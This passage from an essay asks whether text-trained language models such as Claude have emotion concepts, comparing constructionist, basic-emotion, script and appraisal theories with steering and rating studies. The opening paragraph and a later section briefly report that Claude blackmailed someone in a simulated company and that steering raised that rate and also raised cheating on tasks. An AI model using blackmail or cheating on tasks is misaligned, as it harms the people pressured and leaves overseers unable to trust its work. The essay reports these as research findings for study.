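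They also affected what Claude did. In a simulated company where the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, it did so 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that strengthening "desperate" while weakening "calm" raised this rate to 72%, and doing the opposite reduced it to 0%. They nevertheless doubt that Claude has functional emotions.

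Barenholtz's word averages can't explain these changes in behaviour, because they show only what information the text contains, not what a model does with it. But steering doesn't show what the "desperate" vector represents. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that stories about desperate people are also stories about people running out of options. The vector might therefore represent the situation, and seem emotional because people use emotional language to describe it.

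In the original experiments, strengthening the "desperate" signal made Claude cheat more on its tasks, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Weakening the "calm" signal also increased cheating and made the writing visibly agitated. Peiris thinks this fits a representation of situations better than one of emotions. The evidence is not decisive, because people can also act out of desperation while sounding composed. Peiris suggests checking whether other features linked to cheating become active before the desperation signal rises. If they do, the signal may only accompany the situation that leads to cheating.

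For constructionists the contrast is less sharp, since they think that knowing about desperation includes knowing what kinds of situation make people desperate.

### Does this structure come from text?

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 first to predict text and then to be an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues trace the emotion representations to the first stage, but the model they studied had been through both. Hollowell therefore applied the procedure to the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has had no assistant training, using new stories written by Claude. The table shows how well the main patterns among the emotion vectors matched human ratings of 45 emotions. For the last row, Hollowell used only the fixed numbers that Gemma assigns to each word or word fragment before its layers process the text, much as Barenholtz did.

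| Source of the vectors | Pleasantness | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Base Gemma, two-thirds of the way through | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Base Gemma, before the first layer | 0.48 | 0.18 |

So a model can acquire much of this structure without training as an assistant. The vocabulary already contains a good deal of the information about pleasantness, but Gemma has to process words in context to represent activation well. Hollowell doesn't count the activation result as a successful replication, because it appeared only in the later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions.

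Claude wrote the stories, so the vectors show how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes about it. Hollowell tested the vectors on documents from other sources and found that those for similar emotions tended to be active at the same places in the text (r = 0.907), but this analysis covered only the documents that activated the vectors most strongly. The replication didn't include steering, so it can't show whether the vectors would influence what base Gemma writes.

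### Tidier than human concepts

A model could arrange emotions much as people do while representing each one quite differently. A revised version of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared eight models, including newer ones such as GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 72 Americans. The models and the people rated 270 everyday situations on 17 questions, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it required. Each description named one of 15 emotions, as in "Imagine that you recently..." followed by "and you felt guilt".

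The researchers then trained a simple program to identify the emotion from the ratings. Its accuracy, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.26 with the human ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' ratings. The models rated different situations involving the same emotion more alike than people did, and distinguished more sharply between emotions. Ratings also varied less from model to model than between groups of people.

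Part of this difference may come from how the researchers collected the human ratings. Only about four people rated each situation, and different people rated different situations, so variation among human ratings of guilt partly reflects differences between people, whereas each model's ratings came from one source. The extra variety in the human ratings is not just error, though. The researchers report that their findings hold after allowing for sampling noise, and that people's individual tendencies were fairly consistent from one half of their ratings to the other (r = 0.66).

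Constructionists regard variety within an emotion as essential to it. A model that treats most cases of guilt alike has learned to group them but not all the ways they differ. This may be because people are more likely to write "guilt" when the case is clear.

Naming the emotion may also have made the models' ratings more uniform. When the researchers left out the emotion word, the models separated the emotions less sharply and their ratings within each emotion varied more, though the ratings were still more categorical than people's. Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis would predict roughly this result if it applied to models. But without the word, the models interpreted the situation as involving a different emotion 47% of the time, which could blur the categories by itself.

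The study also tested OLMo 3, a model family with published versions from several stages of training. At every stage, ratings within an emotion varied little. Emotions became sharply separated after a middle stage that used a lot of reasoning material, and later training hardly changed this. At least in this family, human feedback doesn't seem to be what makes the categories so tidy.

Models also differ from people when they can say whatever they like about a word. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensations and actions, inner states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. Compared with people in an earlier study, the models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states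 and emotions. The best model's pattern of answers across the nouns correlated with people's at only 0.37, whereas the expected correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate how strongly words related to emotion, touch, morality and other dimensions. The best reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models did better. So the models can draw on information about emotion when a question requires it, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do. They may also treat the listing task as a request for a definition, since companies train many of them to give informative answers.

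### What the text leaves out

Text seems to convey some kinds of knowledge better than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of four models. In 16 of 28 comparisons for features such as pleasantness, activation and concreteness, a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions with different parts of the body.

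Models matched valence and arousal, the two dimensions psychologists use to describe affect, better than they matched the senses, which include interoception. A model can therefore learn that people find terror unpleasant and intense but learn less about which words involve sensations inside the body.

In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note that two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, had learned only from language, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The models trained on images matched people better on features related to vision. Images can give a model information about what a scowl looks like, but they don't give it bodily sensations such as a racing heart.

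These models are now old, and their low scores don't prove that text lacks the missing information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings of sensation and movement. The extra training may have taught the models to use information they already had, but the ratings came from people, so it may also have given them information drawn from bodily experience.

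Research on colour shows how much a learner can pick up without sight. Studies described in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* recovered the positions of colours in a standard colour space from the activations that colour words produced in language models. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, GPT-4 named colours from their numerical codes and grouped the same codes differently in Russian and English. This shows that the model had learned how each language names colours, but not that the two languages gave it different perceptions, because the task was to choose names.

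People who have been blind from birth also know a good deal about colour. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes brain-imaging evidence that blind and sighted people share a form of colour knowledge derived from language, and that sighted people have a second form derived from seeing. Emotion knowledge might likewise have one form from language and another from feeling. That would be harder to test in people, because it is hard to find anyone who has never felt afraid, or at least unpleasantly activated.

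## How much would each theory credit a text-trained model with emotion concepts?

A text-trained model can often tell from a story whether a character is afraid or angry, though it has never had a racing heart. It might know only how people talk about emotions, or it might have some of what goes into emotion concepts, or the concepts themselves. It might even have emotion instances of its own.

Someone who knows how people talk about an emotion may know very little about the emotion or a great deal. A student who had memorised a phrasebook might know that "righteous" often comes before "anger" and nothing else about anger. Li and colleagues tested for more than this, since they gave RoBERTa comments it hadn't seen before, and the questions they tuned for it didn't need to contain emotion words. If a model can infer that a woman dreads praise at work because she once lost a friend over it,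 it has learned something about dread, even if only from how people talk.

### What each reading grants

The communicative reading gives words the smallest role in emotion, but it can readily credit a text-trained model with emotion concepts. On this reading, fear exists independently of the word "fear", much as measles exists independently of its name. A doctor can have the concept of measles without ever having had the disease, so a basic emotion theorist has no reason in principle to deny a model the concept of fear. The model would lack fear itself, because it hasn't inherited the response that the word refers to.

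On the causal reading, how much credit a text-trained model gets depends on what words are supposed to do. If they help people form emotion concepts, the model has had an enormous amount of that help, but it might not be enough without what children also learn from their bodies and other people's faces. If words instead shape a feeling that is already there, as when the word "dread" turns unease into dread, the model has no feeling for them to shape.

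The constitutive reading might seem to offer the model most, because it makes words part of the emotion. But the argument doesn't get very far:

1. Words, or the knowledge they support, are part of an emotion concept.
2. A text-trained model has the words and much of that knowledge.
3. The model therefore has part of what makes up an emotion concept.

Even if words are an essential part of an emotion concept, a model that has the words doesn't necessarily have the whole concept. That would follow only if words were enough, which only the deterministic reading claims. Its defenders usually have in mind people with bodies and ordinary lives. Without that restriction, the deterministic reading would imply that a model has every emotion its vocabulary names. People with alexithymia already give us reason to reject this reading, since many of them know the words for emotions and still can't tell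 what they feel.

Li and colleagues, who include Lindquist, write that if language helps constitute emotion concepts, it "should be a sufficient, though not the only, way" to learn what emotions mean. That doesn't follow, because a part of something needn't be enough to produce the rest. They may have meant only that if people get much of their knowledge of emotion through language, text should contain enough of it for a learner to tell emotions apart. Their experiment supports this weaker claim, but a basic emotion theorist can accept it too.

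The phrase "though not the only" is also hard to reconcile with Lindquist's stronger claims. In 2017 she called language necessary for emotion, but if someone could learn what anger means without language, words wouldn't be a necessary part of the concept. She could reply that the other ways of learning add to language rather than replace it.

### Bodily experience as another ingredient

In their longer 2015 paper, Lindquist and colleagues say that past experiences, including sensations from inside the body, also help constitute a person's knowledge of an emotion. A text-trained model has had no such experiences. That doesn't imply it has no emotion concepts, because "help constitute" doesn't mean that bodily experience is necessary for a concept, any more than it means that words are sufficient for one.

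Whether an emotion concept could exist without bodily experience depends on what else it contains. Lindquist and colleagues include propositions, such as that sadness is about loss, which a model can learn from text. But they mention these as an addition to re-enacted feelings, perceptions and actions, which makes re-enactment sound like the main component. If so, a text-trained model has something closer to the addition than to the main component.

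West and colleagues treat affect as necessary for an emotion, so on their theory a model without affect doesn't feel fear, however much it has learned about fear.

Perceiving emotion in someone else also counts as an instance, and it starts from sights and sounds. A text-trained model that reads "her jaw tightened" has only another person's description of the face. A model that also processes images can use its knowledge to interpret a photograph of a scowl, which is closer to what Lindquist and Gendron say an onlooker does. So training on images might justify giving a model some credit for perceiving anger, without bringing it any closer to feeling angry.

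### What Lindquist and Barrett have said about machines

Lindquist helped write the first draft of the RoBERTa paper, so we can fairly treat it as her view. The paper credits the model with "emotion-concept knowledge" and says that even a language model can learn the rich meaning of emotions from language alone, but it doesn't say that the model has emotions.

Li and colleagues also report that setting some of RoBERTa's neurons to zero made no reliable difference for two of the 14 attributes, one of which was how closely an emotion resembles a disgusted face. RoBERTa represented this attribute but apparently didn't use it to identify emotions. Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether such knowledge has to be combined with experience to be useful. Two null results out of 14 are weak evidence that it does, since the method might have missed a small effect.

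Lindquist grants a model emotion-concept knowledge, but it isn't clear how much. In 2015 she and her colleagues described such knowledge as a store of instances, some of which a person has lived through. A text-trained model can have only the instances that come from other people. We can infer that she would credit it with part of an emotion concept, perhaps a large part, but she hasn't said whether that part is enough to count as a concept.

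Barrett ties concepts more closely to the body. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, quotes Barrett's description of the brain as modelling the world "from the perspective of someone who has a body", in the service of allostasis. Allostasis means anticipating the body's needs and preparing to meet them before they arise. On Barrett's theory, a concept of fear helps the brain do this, for instance by raising blood pressure before the person starts to run. A text-trained model predicts what comes next in a document, but it has no body to regulate. Rolls thinks Barrett overemphasizes interoception, and ties emotion to rewards and punishers instead. But a model trained purely to predict text has no rewards to pursue, so it doesn't have emotions on his theory either.

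When asked at MIT in 2018 how to build something humanlike, Barrett said it would need something like a body, meaning several systems that it had to keep in balance. These systems might not have to be physical, and they would be necessary but not sufficient. She added that a brain only needs to have had a body at some point, because it can re-create bodily sensations afterwards, as it does when someone feels pain in a missing limb. A text-trained model has never had a body. Its training data describe how millions of people's hearts reacted when they were frightened, but it can use those descriptions only to produce more text about hearts.

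Barrett made these remarks about what an agent would need to have mental states like ours, before people commonly used chatbots. TIME has since quoted her on chatbots, but only on whether they can give people good emotional support. We therefore have to infer her view of a text-trained model's concepts. Such a model probably lacks emotion concepts in her sense, because it doesn't use what it knows to regulate anything like a body.

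Other researchers have taken Barrett's theory in two directions. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), simulated agents combine interoceptive signals into affect, then combine affect with sensations from outside to form what this report calls emotion concepts. They exchange symbols only after forming these concepts. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also cites Barrett but has nearly the opposite emphasis, treating emotion as more closely tied to the abstract system of language and affect as something researchers could connect to a language model, as they have done with vision. On this view, a text-trained model would have some of what emotion requires but lack affect. Both approaches are compatible with Barrett's theory, since neither affect nor language makes an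 emotion by itself.

However, Barrett, Lindquist and their co-authors would probably object to the claim that such a model has the mental half of fear, since *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* rejects a similar split between bodily states and feelings.

### Could people agree that a model is angry?

On Barrett's view, emotion categories belong to a community. A text-trained model learns these categories from what the community's members write and may pass them on to its users, but it can do this without having states that fall into those categories. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) defines the social reality of emotion as a community's consensus on the emotion concepts it assigns to interoceptive sensations. A text-trained model has no such sensations to which these concepts could be assigned.

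But people can extend their agreements, as they did when they began to accept entries in a bank's computer as money. Suppose they started treating a model's refusals as anger, apologised to it and asked what they had done wrong. If agreement is all it takes, the refusals would then be anger, even though nothing inside the model had changed. Most people would find that hard to accept. Barrett can avoid this conclusion by insisting that the agreement must be about bodily states and actions, but then agreement is not the only thing that makes anger real.

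### Scripts and situations

Russell's theory gives a text-trained model more credit for emotion concepts, though this is an inference from the theory and not something he concluded himself. If the word "fear" names a script in which someone meets danger, feels bad, trembles and runs, anyone who knows the script knows what the word means. Stories contain such scripts, and someone could learn one without feeling anything, as people learn what happens at a coronation without being crowned.

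Russell judges episodes by how closely they resemble the script, so he doesn't need a sharp line between having an emotion and not having one. When Claude blackmailed someone in a simulated company, the episode resembled fear only slightly. It included something like a threat and something like an attempt to escape it, but so does a chess program's moving its queen out of danger. Russell defines core affect as a neurophysiological state that a person can consciously feel, so a language model, which has no neurophysiology, lacks it. The model also lacks the bodily changes that are part of fear.

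Emotion concepts are also fairly easy to acquire on Clore and Ortony's theory, because it distinguishes emotions by the kinds of situation they are about. The theory was one source for the six appraisals among RoBERTa's 14 attributes, and five of the six affected the model's accuracy. It also weakens Peiris's objection that Claude's emotion vectors may represent situations. If fear differs from other kinds of displeasure in being about something bad that may happen, then a model that represents such situations has much of the concept of fear.

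It wouldn't follow that the model is afraid. Fear is displeasure at the prospect, and representing a prospect that would displease someone isn't the same as being displeased. Ortony, Clore and Collins drew this distinction in their 1988 book. They wanted an account of emotion that an AI system could use to reason about people's emotions, but they considered conscious experience central to having an emotion and suspected that machines can't be conscious.

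### Are Claude's emotion vectors too consistent?

Research on emotion vectors in Claude has raised these questions about a particular system. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of emotional people and driven by abstract representations of emotion concepts. This definition assumes that Claude represents emotion concepts.

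Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude has emotion concepts but deny that this amounts to having emotions, even functional ones. They argue that the human brain assembles each instance of fear anew from an appraisal of the situation, and that the resulting brain activity varies between people and between occasions. Claude, by contrast, has a consistent vector for each emotion. They conclude that the vector for fear looks more like a learned representation of what "fear" means than like the flexible process by which a person becomes afraid.

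Some of this consistency comes from the method. Each vector that Hollowell describes is an average over 1,200 stories, so the procedure yields one vector per emotion however much the instances vary. If activations had only two numbers, and fear of an exam produced (4, 0) and fear of a bear (0, 4), the average would be (2, 2), which matches neither. But the method is unlikely to explain all the consistency, because an average that corresponded to nothing in the model probably wouldn't have changed Claude's behaviour as predictably as the "desperate" vector did.

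The comparison with brains is also uneven. Goldenberg and Gross cite *More than labels* as evidence that representations of emotion vary, but the people in that study were only judging emotion words. The main finding was that information about the words was spread widely across the brain, and a widely spread representation can still be consistent. The study also provides little evidence about how much brain activity varies when people are actually afraid. Some of the variation Goldenberg and Gross have in mind is between people, and we can't look for that inside a single model.

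Constructionists could reply that a concept is supposed to be more stable than its instances. Frye and Lindquist write that instances of happiness are united by features more abstract than anything we could observe in a face, body or brain. Something has to represent those features, and a consistent vector might do so. If this reply is right, the vector's consistency counts against its being an instance of fear but not against its being part of a concept of fear. Goldenberg and Gross don't deny that it is part of such a concept.

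But this reply is only partly convincing. Lindquist and colleagues say that an emotion concept is a population of varied instances, not a single best example, and an average over 1,200 stories looks more like the best example. Fear of public humiliation and fear of a bear call for different actions, and someone who has the concept of fear can use it in either case. Averaging removes these differences from the vector, though Claude may represent them elsewhere. Researchers could check whether the differences between individual fear stories and the average help Claude predict that someone afraid of humiliation will hide at home and someone afraid of a bear will climb a tree.

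Goldenberg and Gross have another objection, which doesn't depend on variability. They argue that fear temporarily reorganises a person's mind and body by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and preparing the body to flee, and that these changes are part of the fear. Claude's vectors change what it writes, but Goldenberg and Gross say its processing has the same structure each time it produces a word. That is true of the sequence of calculations, but the weight a model gives to each earlier word depends on the text, and models that reason before answering can vary how long they reason. A model's attention and speed could therefore change in the way Goldenberg and Gross describe, and researchers could measure whether steering produces such changes and how long they last.

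Goldenberg and Gross don't think a model would need a body, facial expressions or conscious feelings to have emotions. They compare it to a threatened crowd, whose members can together show something like fear although the crowd has no body of its own. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust is more willing to call what Claude has functional emotion. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, she compares the term with "memory", which we apply to laptops without supposing that they reminisce. In one of her examples, the "desperate" pattern became active when Claude recognised that it had used much of its computing allowance, and Claude then decided to be efficient. That slightly resembles managing a body's resources, but it involves only one allowance for one task, whereas Barrett thinks an agent would have to keep a set of systems in balance.

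### Can someone have a concept of fear without ever being afraid?

People understand many feelings they have never had. In "Is Pain the Price of Empathy?" (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 people born unable to feel pain. These people rated the pain of situations described in words much as others did. But their ratings were lower and more variable when they watched videos of people getting hurt, without seeing or hearing how the victims reacted.

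This supports the view that language can give someone a usable concept of a feeling she has never had. It also suggests that verbal tests may overstate how well she understands the feeling, and researchers nearly always test language models in words. Comparing a model to people who can't feel pain also makes the model's case look stronger than it is, because these people still feel fear, hunger and sadness, and can draw on them to imagine what pain is like.

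Philosophers have also argued that people can have a concept by relying on others who understand it better. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still meant elms because other speakers could tell the two apart. Tyler Burge imagined a man who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong, but he must have the concept of arthritis to be wrong about it. Similarly, a model's word "dread" might mean dread because the model got it from people who have felt dread. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a similar case in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024).

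But this settles only what the word refers to, not how much the model understands. Putnam's example depends on his knowing so little about elms. Also, Burge's patient accepts the doctor's correction because he means to talk about the same disease, and people disagree about whether a language model means anything.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate one of them. It does well until the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, which Bender and Koller thought the octopus couldn't answer. A current model would probably give sensible advice, because people have written so much about bears. So the example no longer shows that text can't teach a system why bears are dangerous,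 though the octopus still has no experience of being chased by one.

The glue hypothesis gives constructionists a more specific reason for doubt. A text-trained model has no memories of an insult or a broken computer, so the word "anger" has no remembered instances to bind together. The model does learn from descriptions of such episodes, which vary in many of the same ways as the episodes themselves. Learning to group these descriptions is somewhat like part of what a child does with the word's help. But the model hasn't learned to interpret a new bodily sensation as anger, which constructionists think is the main use of an emotion concept.

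If the man with the Sunday unease typed his symptoms into a chatbot, it could suggest "dread" as readily as his sister did, and he might find the suggestion just as helpful. But his sister could also apply the concept to her own tight stomach. On Lindquist's theory, we can say the chatbot has an incomplete concept. On Barrett's, the chatbot has a more basic fault, because it has nothing to regulate. For Russell, Clore and Ortony, that needn't be a fault in the concept.

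| Theory or reading | Emotion concept | Emotion instance | Emotion category | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative reading | Yes, as a doctor can have the concept of measles | No, it lacks the inherited response | Can learn to recognise it from reports | Inferred |
| Causal reading | Yes, if words can teach it without bodily experience | No, it has no affect for words to shape | Can learn it from how people use words | Inferred |
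| Constitutive reading | At least one ingredient | At most one ingredient | Can learn what people have agreed | Inferred |
| Deterministic reading, applied to models | Yes | Yes | Its vocabulary settles which ones it has | Inferred |
| Lindquist | Knowledge from language, but no re-enacted experience | Doesn't feel emotion; with images, might perceive it | Can learn it from the culture's writing | Knowledge stated in 2023; the rest inferred |
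| Barrett | Probably not, without something like a body to regulate | No, for the same reason | Can learn it and pass it on | Need for something like a body stated in 2018; the rest inferred |
| Russell | Yes, if it knows the script | Only a slight resemblance | Can apply the script's name | Inferred |
| Clore and Ortony | Yes, if it knows which situations the emotion is about | No, without conscious experience | Can sort situations into types | Doubts about machine emotion stated in 1988; the rest inferred |
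| Goldenberg and Gross | Yes, Claude represents emotion concepts | No, unless its processing is reorganised for a time | No claim | Stated in 2026 |
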